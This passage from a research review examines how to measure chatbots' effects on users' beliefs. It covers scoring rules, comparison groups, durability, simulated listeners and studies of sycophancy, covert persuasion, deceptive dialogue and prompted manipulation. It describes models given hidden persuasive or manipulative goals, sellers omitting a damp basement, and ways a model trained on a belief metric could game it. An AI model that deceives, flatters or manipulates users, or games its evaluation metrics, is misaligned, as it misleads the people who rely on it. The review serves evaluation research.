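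The Brier and logarithmic scores also differ in which levels of confidence they emphasize. People act once their confidence passes a threshold that depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be. Someone might try a cheap supplement at 30% confidence but give up a prescribed drug for it only at 95%. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score in effect weights every threshold equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0% and 100%. By their formula, the logarithmic score gives a 99% threshold about 25 times as much weight as a 50% threshold. The Brier score is a reasonable default for everyday questions, and the logarithmic score is better suited to decisions that people should make only when they are nearly certain.

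### The users an average hides

Even a well-chosen score can mislead when averaged over users. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a false claim with a chatbot, and all start out 50% confident that it is true. Afterwards, 980 have dropped to 45%, and 20 have risen to 99%. The average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.218. About 6% of the users could reach 99% before the average got worse. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to confident errors, but in this example it also improves, from 0.693 to 0.678.

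These 20 people may matter more than the other 980 combined, because someone who is 99% sure might stop taking a medicine, while a drop from 50% to 45% will rarely change what anyone does.

Evaluators should therefore report the share of users harmed beyond a threshold, as well as the average. For instance, they could give the proportion of users whose Brier score worsened by more than 0.2, and the proportion who ended above 90% or 99% confidence in an important falsehood. Chandra and colleagues set a precedent by counting catastrophic spirals in their simulations. Evaluators should choose the thresholds in advance, based on the decision the results will inform. They also need the same figures from a comparison group, because people give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice, and some will cross a threshold by chance.

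Rare harms also require large studies. If 2% of users are badly misled, a study with 24 participants will probably include none of them.

Nobody can observe what a user would have believed without the conversation. An experiment can estimate the average difference by randomly assigning people to a conversation or an alternative. But Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even a perfect experiment generally can't determine what fraction of people a change has harmed. An average effect of zero might mean that nobody was affected, or that some people's gains cancelled out other people's losses. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) makes the same point about medical treatments, which can help patients on average while harming some of them.

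An experiment can, however, put limits on the fraction. Suppose that 10% of people who talk to a chatbot end up above 90% confidence in a falsehood, compared with 6% of people who use a search engine. Then at least 4% of people would have stayed below that level with the search engine but exceeded it with the chatbot. The figure could be as high as 10% if the search engine would have misled none of the people whom the chatbot misled. Kallus shows how to narrow this range using what the researchers know about each person beforehand. In a chatbot study, a person's initial belief would be an obvious choice.

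### When there is no agreed truth

None of these scores can be computed without a value for $y_i$, and many questions people ask chatbots don't have one. Experts may disagree about whether a minimum wage reduces employment, and whether the government should raise it also depends on values. One could object that a measure of belief accuracy is useless for the topics where people worry most about a chatbot's influence, or that it just enforces the evaluator's own opinions.

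An evaluator can avoid the problem by asking only about settled facts. Luettgau and colleagues did this for political topics, taking their true statements from reports by think tanks of varied political leanings so that the list would not favour one side. But the evaluator then no longer measures the contested conclusion, even if the user will act on it. In this experiment, for example, a factual accuracy score can't be used to tell whether the shift in people's political views improved them.

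For scientific questions with incomplete evidence, the evaluator can compare a user's confidence with what the evidence supports. If a panel of experts judges that the supplement has a 15% chance of working, the error is the squared difference between the user's confidence and 0.15. When a user goes from 60% to 80%, the error rises from 0.20 to 0.42. A user whom the chatbot convinces that the supplement certainly doesn't work also has a small error, because the evidence doesn't justify that certainty either. This measure extends the Brier score. If the panel is right about the 15%, the equation above shows that the expected Brier score is this squared difference plus a constant that no conversation can change.

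The right number is hard to find. Suppose one expert says 5% and another says 40%. Both would agree that the user who went from 60% to 80% did worse. But if a user goes from 30% to 15%, that is an improvement by the first expert's figure and a harm by the second's. An evaluator can check whether the verdict holds across the range of expert opinion and report no result when it doesn't. Panels are also slow and expensive, and a chatbot that uses newer or better evidence than the panel had will lose points for it.

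### Using deliberation as the standard

Neither approach works for policy questions that depend on values. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging a chatbot's influence against a fair process for changing people's minds, the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens state their views on some proposals, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then state their views again. People who disagree about a wealth tax might still agree that this is a good way to form an opinion on it.

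Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. They then recruited 4,088 people in the United States. Each participant rated their support for proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models (including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4), and rated the proposals again. The models had no instructions to persuade. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing a topic from the effect of simply using a chatbot.

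On average, the conversations moved opinion in directions similar to those in the polls. The association between the two sets of changes was statistically significant for the proposals about American politics ($p = 0.02$) and for those about chatbots ($p = 0.01$), but there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls on American politics but was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Participants' views had also become slightly more spread out after the conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy may explain this but did not test it.

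It isn't clear that a wider spread of views is a bad sign. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports on two large online deliberative polls covering 32 countries. The views of people who deliberated converged on some issues and diverged on others, while the views of people who only answered the survey twice consistently converged. Some of the change in any poll may therefore come from answering the same questions again, which makes before-and-after changes a less reliable standard.

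More seriously, the benchmark can't detect one-sided arguments. A chatbot that gave users only the arguments for a wealth tax would score well on that proposal if the citizens in the poll had also moved towards supporting it. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) acknowledges that models could move people in the right direction for the wrong reasons. The benchmark also compares average changes in opinion, so it can miss a small group of users who moved to an extreme.

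The polls also have weaknesses. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, a different sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently, and the results go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll. A chatbot might also inform people better than a poll does, yet score lower for moving them in a different direction. For these reasons, the researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat a zero or negative correlation as a cause for concern, and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether models affect people's belief in true information.

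## Choosing what to compare the conversation with, and when to measure

Suppose a user's Brier score for a set of statements, where lower is better, falls from 0.25 to 0.20 after a ten-minute chat. If the user had spent those ten minutes on a web search instead, the score might have fallen to 0.15. In that case, the chat improved the score by 0.05 compared with doing nothing, but left it 0.05 worse than a web search would have.

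### Estimating the net effect

The net effect of a conversation is the user's score after it minus the score the same user would have had otherwise. This is the earlier measure of epistemic harm, so a positive net effect is a harm. In an experiment that randomly assigns people to the chatbot or the alternative, the estimate of the average net effect is the difference between the two groups' average scores:

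$$\text{net effect} = \bar{S}_{\text{chat}} - \bar{S}_{\text{alternative}}$$

This formula doesn't include the scores from before the conversation, because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, on average. Those scores are still worth collecting because they make the estimate more precise. But a before-and-after change can't replace a comparison group, since people may change their answers after thinking about the questions since the first survey or seeing something in the news.

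Detecting small net effects requires large studies. Assuming Brier scores vary between users with a standard deviation of 0.15, a study needs about 140 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, and about 3,500 per group for the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.01.

Users also differ in what they would otherwise have done. Suppose 60% of the chatbot's users would have searched the web and 40% would have done nothing, and the figures above hold for both groups. The average net effect is then $0.6 \times 0.05 - 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.01$, a slight harm. If the percentages were reversed, it would be a slight benefit.

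### What each comparison can answer

Ben Tappin (2026), in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, argues that many researchers and journalists overlook this dependence on the alternative. Medical researchers are used to it, and usually test a new drug against the existing treatment because patients would otherwise have received that. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the existing treatment. The right comparison depends on the question being asked.

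| What the comparison group gets | Question it answers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A chat about an unrelated topic | Did discussing this subject change people's beliefs? | Even a poor source of information may look good |
| A fact sheet | Does conversation do better or worse than reading the facts? | Few users would have read one |
| A web search | Would people have done better by looking it up? | Search engines now show AI-written answers too |
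| The same chatbot, told to present evidence impartially | How much harm comes from the way the chatbot selects and presents evidence? | The model may not manage to be impartial |
| The developer's previous model | Is the new version better or worse for users? | Both versions may be harmful |
| Whatever people would normally do | Are people better off with the chatbot than without it? | It is hard to find out what they would normally do |

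A study can include several comparisons. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), half of the participants talked to a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump. A quarter read a fact-checked list of 15 pieces of information with citations, and a quarter had an irrelevant chat. Comparing the dialogue with the irrelevant chat shows whether it had any effect, and comparing it with the list helps show whether people needed a dialogue or just the facts.

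For the selective answers about the anxiety supplement, the most informative comparison is an impartial version of the same chatbot. Both groups then have a conversation of similar length with an equally fluent model, and the main difference is which trials they hear about. This only works if the comparison version really is impartial. Tappin discusses an experiment published in *Science* in which people described a real conflict with someone in their lives to a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. But in one of the experiments, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference between the groups combines the effects of flattery and condemnation.

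Tappin also points out that most people would not otherwise have taken their conflict to a hostile chatbot. They might have talked to a spouse or a friend, who could be more sycophantic than the chatbot. The experiment measures the effect of making a chatbot more sycophantic. That measurement is useful to a developer, but it can't show whether people would be better off without the chatbot.

The choice of comparison could also have legal consequences. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to cause people to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global turnover. According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" means. A court could take it to mean no AI at all,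 a different version of the same AI, or another source of information, and its verdict might depend on which meaning it chose.

There is still little evidence about what chatbots replace. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 election. Over the previous four weeks, 54% had used television to find out about politics, 36% social media, 29% internet search and 9% chatbots. A web search is therefore not the obvious alternative for every political question. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people stop using a service for a while. What chatbots replace will also change as they spread, because a friend someone would otherwise have called may now be using a chatbot too.

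### Chatbots and search engines on political questions

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with web search. Each of the 1,147 participants researched two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy), using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral). The other two topics showed how much each participant's ratings of true and false statements changed without any research.

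Research widened the gap between people's ratings of true and false statements by 0.26 on the statistical model's scale (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (−0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, averaging 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the result as "chatbots left people better informed, not worse". That is true compared with doing no research, but the best estimate is that chatbots made almost no difference compared with search.

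The evidence that chatbots and search are equally effective is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they count the fact that their interval contains this whole range as evidence of equality. But a test of equality requires the interval to fit inside the range. Their interval is so wide that chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less effective than search to about 50% more effective. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* provides some support for the original conclusion. In two survey experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in the United States, people who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, but not substantively more or less than people who used Google.

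In a second trial, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-4o with versions told to be sycophantic or persuasive. The instructions made no detectable difference to the accuracy of people's beliefs (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). Sycophancy could still be harmful, because opposite effects on different people would cancel out in the average. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user already believed, and the persuasive one argued for a side chosen at random, so both could have moved some people towards the truth and others away from it. A better test would report results separately for people who started out right and people who started out wrong.

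Both products in the main comparison have also changed. The chatbots in the trial couldn't search the web, and the search condition involved no AI. Chatbots now often search the web, and search engines often put an AI-written summary above the results.

### Medical advice from models that know the answer

Chatbots and search performed about equally on politics, but chatbots did worse in a trial on medical advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of imaginary patients, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants said what might be wrong and chose what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant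 conditions.

Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use at home. The last group mostly searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group had significantly higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people using the models, by a factor of 1.76, and did about equally well at choosing an action.

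Much of the models' knowledge never reached the users' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users hadn't told them enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of which were correct, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

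A claim-level check of these transcripts would have caught some of the problem, since so many of the suggestions were wrong, but a test of the models' medical knowledge would have missed it. Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

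People who used their usual methods named a relevant condition more often than people who used the chatbot. Without that comparison group, a developer would see only that a third of the chatbot's users named one, and might conclude that the chatbot had helped that third.

The models date from 2024. People with real symptoms might also describe their symptoms more carefully than people role-playing a patient. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using those models will do better too.

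### Users shape their own conversations

In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) looked for what separated good conversations from bad ones in 397 conversations about politics in the United States and India. The 152 participants took a knowledge test and rated their confidence before and after talking to a Llama model. The model had news articles and instructions to act as a tutor, guiding people through the evidence without giving them the answers.

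People's confidence rose more when more of the chatbot's text was explanation. Only part of this increase was associated with signs of reflection in what they wrote. Explanations improved knowledge only through the user's engagement, which the researchers measured by counting words that express reasoning, doubt or certainty. An explanation could therefore make people feel better informed without teaching them much, which is a good reason to measure both confidence and accuracy. Longer conversations mainly helped reflective users who already felt able to understand politics.

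These findings come from comparing conversations with one another, so they can't show whether talking to the chatbot taught people more than reading the articles would have. They also don't establish that the explanations caused the gains, because curious people may both ask questions that draw out more explanation and learn more from whatever they read.

Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, show that random assignment doesn't solve this problem. In their example, researchers randomly assign people to a polite or a rude chatbot to see how incivility affects trust in democratic institutions. A therapist assigned to the rude chatbot calms it down, and the conversation turns out fairly civil. An internet troll assigned to the same chatbot insults it back, and the conversation gets much worse. Comparing everyone assigned to the rude chatbot with everyone assigned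 to the polite one gives the effect of *assignment*. But if the researchers compare the rude conversations with the civil ones, the difference partly reflects the kinds of people who had them.

The same mistake is easy to make with the supplement. Suppose half of the users are sceptics who start out 30% confident that the supplement works and ask about failed trials. The other half start at 60% and never ask. The chatbot mentions the three large trials only to users who ask. Afterwards the sceptics are 20% confident and the others 70%. Someone reading the transcripts would find that users who heard about the large trials ended up 50 points less confident than those who didn't. But 30 of those points existed before the conversation, and the sceptics might have discounted the small trials even without hearing about the large ones.

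For a developer choosing between two models, the effect of assignment is the right quantity, because the developer controls which model people get but not what they say to it. Each model has to stay the same throughout the study. If one is updated halfway through, or learns from earlier participants, the estimate no longer describes a single system.

Finding out which part of a conversation caused the harm requires randomisation within the conversation. Fresh and Shin suggest randomising individual messages. For example, whenever a user asks whether the supplement works, the experimenters could randomise whether the next reply includes the large trials. Users who received the two versions would have had similar conversations up to that point, so a later difference in their beliefs would be an effect of that reply. The difference would not be due to the omission alone, because a reply that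 adds three trials is also longer and sounds more negative. The experimenters could reduce this problem by replacing the omitted trials with other true material of the same length. The result would apply only to conversations in which someone asks the question.

Until researchers run such experiments, we should treat findings about subsets of conversations with caution. One such finding is that GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories in the most accurate quarter of its conversations, but users helped determine which conversations those were.

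### Measuring straight away and later

Most of the trials described so far measured beliefs within minutes of the conversation. That timing suits decisions people make at once, such as whether to call an ambulance. A belief about vaccines or a pension may matter only months later, and by then the user may have forgotten the chat, read something that contradicts it, or talked to the chatbot again.

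Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 paper *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* is the best-known evidence that a chatbot's effects can last. In a short conversation, GPT-4 Turbo argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, relative to a control group who chatted about something unrelated, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later.

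There is no comparable two-month figure for conversations that mislead people. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, the researchers corrected the model's false claims as soon as they had measured the change in belief. Leaving people misled for two months to see whether the false belief lasts would be hard to justify. The evidence on durability therefore comes mostly from conversations that improved people's beliefs or concerned harmless subjects, and it may not apply to false beliefs that users would rather keep.

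A correction can also last without making the user better at judging new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking to an AI reduced people's belief in false news but didn't give them a lasting ability to tell true from false. A follow-up survey should therefore include some statements that the conversation didn't cover.

The comparison group needs to answer the follow-up survey too, since the news may have changed everyone's beliefs in the meantime. A delay can also reverse the result. In the example at the start, the web search beat the chat by 0.05. If people forget most of what they skimmed on websites but remember the chat, the search group might be back at 0.22 a month later and the chat group at 0.21. Dropout can do the same if the people the chatbot misled most are less likely to return for the second survey.

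### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Testing repeated conversations requires people to use a chatbot for weeks. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, they instructed one group's chatbot to argue covertly against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

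The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Seven weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was building up.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added suggested conversation topics and an economics story to everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. But rarity explains only part of the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words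 per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing may account for some of the remaining gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. In a separate test before the eight weeks began, the team paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The groups differed by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. These estimates are too imprecise to show how fast such effects fade, but fading at that rate would explain only a small part of a tenfold gap.

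The experiment is good evidence that a company would struggle to change political opinions by slipping short arguments into unrelated chats. Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and said they were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects on more polarised issues, but say a company might have more influence if it retrained its model rather than just changing its instructions.

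It is much weaker evidence about selective answers like the one on the supplement. Someone who asks whether a supplement works has already raised the subject, so the chatbot doesn't need an opening to bring it up. The covert chatbot also argued against its users, whereas a sycophantic one agrees with them, and in Chandra and colleagues' simulations agreement let a false belief reinforce itself. Because all three groups used ordinary commercial models, any harm those models do by default was the same in each group, so the comparison couldn't detect it. Measuring that harm would require another group that spent the same eight weeks with an impartial chatbot or with none.

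## Choosing between simulated listeners and human participants

Adding such a group would have meant recruiting about a thousand more people for eight weeks. A developer who releases a new model every few months can't do that for each release. A cheaper option is a simulated listener, a language model or formula that stands in for the user and estimates what the user would believe. One example is the ideal Bayesian user who talked to the factual sycophant. Simulation avoids misleading real people, and an evaluator can reset the simulated listener and run it through a second conversation, which is impossible with a person. But these advantages matter only if the simulated listener ends up with roughly the beliefs a person would.

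### Belief misalignment

Belief misalignment, a metric that Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, measures how much further from the truth a listener's beliefs are after a dialogue than before it. One language model plays a speaker who knows $k$ facts, and another plays the listener. A language model then reports what the listener believes at the start and after each of the speaker's $n$ replies. If $\phi_i$ is 1 when statement $i$ is true and 0 when it is false, and $b_i$ is the listener's belief in it, then

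$$\text{belief misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{end}}\right| - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\phi_i - b_i^{\text{start}}\right|\right)$$

A positive score means that the listener ended up further from the truth.

In the researchers' four tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls.

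The metric can catch false beliefs that a check of individual replies misses. In an additional example, a customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen, and the support agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". The simulated customer comes to believe, falsely, that the laptop has a touchscreen, a long battery life and a light body. A language model checked each of the agent's replies for deception and flagged none.

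To validate the metric, 20 people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and at 0.61 with a count of false statements. A simpler metric, which adds up all changes in belief, toward or away from the truth, correlated at 0.74. With only 60 dialogues, the 95% interval for the 0.79 correlation is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so belief misalignment's advantage over the simpler metric could easily be due to chance.

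The raters judged how deceptive the speaker was but did not report what they would have believed in the listener's place, so a high correlation with their ratings doesn't show that the simulated beliefs were realistic.

Two of the paper's examples suggest that they sometimes weren't. In one, a charity worker talks about a planned community kitchen in nearly every reply and never admits that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The dialogue scores 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to this kind of omission. But the simulated donor already believed that the charity had helped 100 children, so that belief added nothing to the score. The score rose because the donor came to believe, falsely, that the charity had high administrative costs, and stopped believing in the kitchen, which was real.

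In the other example, half of the score comes from a patient who stops believing that exercise boosts energy, even though the nutritionist called it one of the most effective methods. This patient didn't want to exercise, so the model may have treated the patient's reluctance as disbelief.

Oddly, telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to lie about the house lowered its score from 0.68 to 0.47, and telling it to be honest raised the score to 0.75. The researchers suggest that models may overcorrect when told to be honest. Unreliable reports of the listener's beliefs could also explain the result.

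### Selling a house with a damp basement

The formula has a problem even if the listener reports its beliefs perfectly. Suppose a seller knows that a house is spacious, that it has a garage, and that its basement is damp. The buyer starts out 50% confident in each of three claims: the house is spacious, it has a garage, and its basement is dry. The total error is therefore 1.5. The seller truthfully mentions the space and the garage but not the basement, and the buyer's confidence in each of the first two claims rises to 95%. How confident the buyer then is that the basement is dry depends on the listener.

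| Buyer | Belief in a dry basement | Total error | Total error if the basement counts five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pitch | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Updates only on what the seller says | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Assumes that a good house has a good basement | 0.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Takes the silence as a warning | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

By the unweighted total error, the pitch informs all three buyers, including the one who is now 80% sure that a damp basement is dry. That buyer's beliefs about two minor facts became more accurate, which outweighs the expensive mistake about the basement. Squaring the errors doesn't fix this, because the buyer's total still falls from 0.75 to 0.645.

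A damp basement costs far more than a missing garage. If we therefore give the basement five times the weight, the same pitch counts as harmful (3.5 to 4.1). But no weight makes it count as harmful for a buyer who updates only on what the seller says, because that buyer's belief about the basement never changes.

Abdulhai and colleagues assume a listener of this literal kind in their formal model, one who trusts each stated fact and ignores the rest. They deliberately left out connections between facts. In their example, a seller truthfully mentions many bathrooms, which leads the buyer to assume there are many bedrooms. They thought human raters would struggle to judge such cases reliably. The language model that reports the listener's beliefs may still draw such inferences, but they may not be the same ones a human buyer would draw.

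The formula also compares the listener only with their own starting point. A candid seller would have left the buyer 5% confident in a dry basement, with a total error of 0.15. Compared with that candid pitch, the one-sided pitch harms every buyer in the table, by between 0.15 and 0.75. An evaluator can easily add this comparison with a simulated listener by running the same listener through a candid pitch.

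The choice of starting point affects how the published results should be read. Abdulhai and colleagues rescale their averages to run from 0 to 1, and the raw scores in the house task mostly lay between −1 and 0.5. If the rescaling maps that range evenly, a score of about 0.67 means that the buyer's accuracy did not change. With ordinary instructions, the eight models they tested scored between 0.20 and 0.67 on this task. If so, the average simulated buyer's beliefs became more accurate after talking with nearly every model, even though the paper describes the scores as levels of deception.

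### Using the score to train a model

Abdulhai and colleagues also used belief misalignment as a training reward. They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house task with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns more reward. The best version scored 0.11 for belief misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. That is a reduction of 77.6%, though the percentage depends on where zero falls on the rescaled measure. The best version's average reward for the sales task itself was 0.40, compared with 0.53 for the standard version.

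This shows that training can change the score a great deal, but not that human buyers would be better informed, because the researchers used the same metric to train and test the model. A model rewarded on this metric could learn several shortcuts to a higher score.

In the house example, if the simulated listener ignores omissions, the seller can earn a good score by stating a few easy truths and never mentioning the basement. A misleading seller can also improve its score by padding the conversation, because the added error is divided by the number of replies. A pitch that raises the total error by 0.6 scores 0.2 over three replies but only 0.06 over ten. A model could even learn phrases that sway the simulated listener but not a person. Nothing in the results shows that the trained seller did any of this, but only a test with human buyers could rule it out.

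### How simulated listeners differ from people

Some simulated listeners are very easy to persuade. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked human participants how strongly they believed a statement after each message from a persuasive chatbot. Of the 84 people whose beliefs they sorted into groups, 44 barely changed their belief. The other 40 shifted by an average of 44 points out of 100, mostly early on, and then moved partway back.

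The researchers then prompted language models to play the listener. These simulated listeners changed their beliefs more when the persuader just repeated that the statement was true (or false) than when GPT-5 argued the case. In one dialogue about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments changed the listener's belief by less than one point, while repetition changed it by 89. Ranked against five leading models, repetition came first with one type of simulated listener and second with another. A developer who relied on either type would draw the wrong conclusions about which model persuades people best.

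Moore and colleagues also built a listener with an explicit network of related beliefs, which a fixed rule updates after each message. Bare repetition ranked last with this listener. A language model judge scored its behaviour 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80 for real participants and 65 for an ordinary prompted listener. But its beliefs had an average error of 0.143 when compared with those of real people who had started from similar positions, against 0.145 for the ordinary listener. It seems to behave more like a person than the ordinary listener does, without predicting people much better. A network could still represent the step from "nice garage" to "dry basement", but someone would have to build one for each topic.

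Other simulated listeners don't change their minds the way people do. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on three topics, including universal basic income. They matched each person with a simulated one who had the same starting opinion, age, personality scores and other characteristics. Five of the six models tested got the average final opinion about right, but the simulated people changed their opinions more often than the real ones, and by smaller amounts. This is a serious flaw for measuring harm, because the users who matter most may be the few whose opinions change a lot.

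The simulations also needed each person's real starting opinion. When the models had to infer it from demographics and personality, all six failed to predict people's final opinions. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors may compound over a long conversation, since each round starts from the opinion simulated in the previous one. An evaluator should therefore survey real users about their starting beliefs, even when everything after that is simulated.

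Simulated listeners also probably don't respond to the same arguments as people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people announce when a reply has changed their view. Each pair contained one reply that had succeeded and one that had not. Eight models judged each reply separately and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. If this carries over to chatbots, a simulated listener may underestimate how much an omitted fact would have changed a user's mind. Polling several models wouldn't solve the problem, because the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

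Most of this evidence concerns opinions, but the medical trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that simulated listeners are also unreliable stand-ins for people on questions with factual answers. The researchers repeated the trial with language models playing the patients, and the simulated patients did better than the human participants had. The simulated patients' results also varied less and only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

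One reason may be that simulated users offer information and ask useful questions more readily than people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed little of people's frustration or ambiguity, which made the chatbots look more successful than they were. A simulated user who volunteers every symptom, or asks about the basement unprompted, will seldom be misled by what a chatbot leaves out.

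### Manipulative language and changed beliefs

Could a developer skip the listener and simply search transcripts for manipulative language? Two large studies with human participants suggest that this wouldn't work.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions the chatbot had a hidden aim, which could be harmful (selling something, for instance) or benign. The dataset, called PUPPET, records how strongly people agreed with a related statement before and after the chat. The researchers ran existing detectors of manipulation and deception on all the transcripts and compared the scores with how much people's beliefs had changed. Only one of the nine scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.14.

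Asking a model to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each transcript along with the person's first rating and predicted the second. Their predictions correlated moderately with the real changes, at 0.38 to 0.46, but were little or no more accurate than assuming no change. People's ratings moved up or down by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would give an average error of about 16 points. The models' average errors ranged from 14.3 to 16.6. Including personal details about the participants made little difference.

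The models were better at predicting averages, because many of their errors cancelled out. The mean error was between 0.1 and 2.8 points. But an error of 2.8 points would be more than half the 4.6-point rise in conspiracy belief that GPT-4o produced when told to use only accurate arguments.

The larger study, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as promoting one of two supplements, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without instructions to use those tactics, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

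In the public policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the researchers found no significant difference between the two conditions in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, and maligning other people with more. These associations are exploratory, and the model may have appealed to fear because people were already resisting. The results also varied by subject. In the investment conversations, the model strengthened more people's existing preferences when it had instructions to manipulate.

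The comparison group in this study read six one-sided cards instead of chatting. For supplements, they saw three favourable reviews of one product and three unfavourable reviews of the other. A result of "no difference" therefore means that the chatbot moved people about as much as slanted reading did. It doesn't show how either compares with balanced information. This baseline also affects comparisons between topics, since the chatbot looked weakest on health, where the cards were most persuasive.

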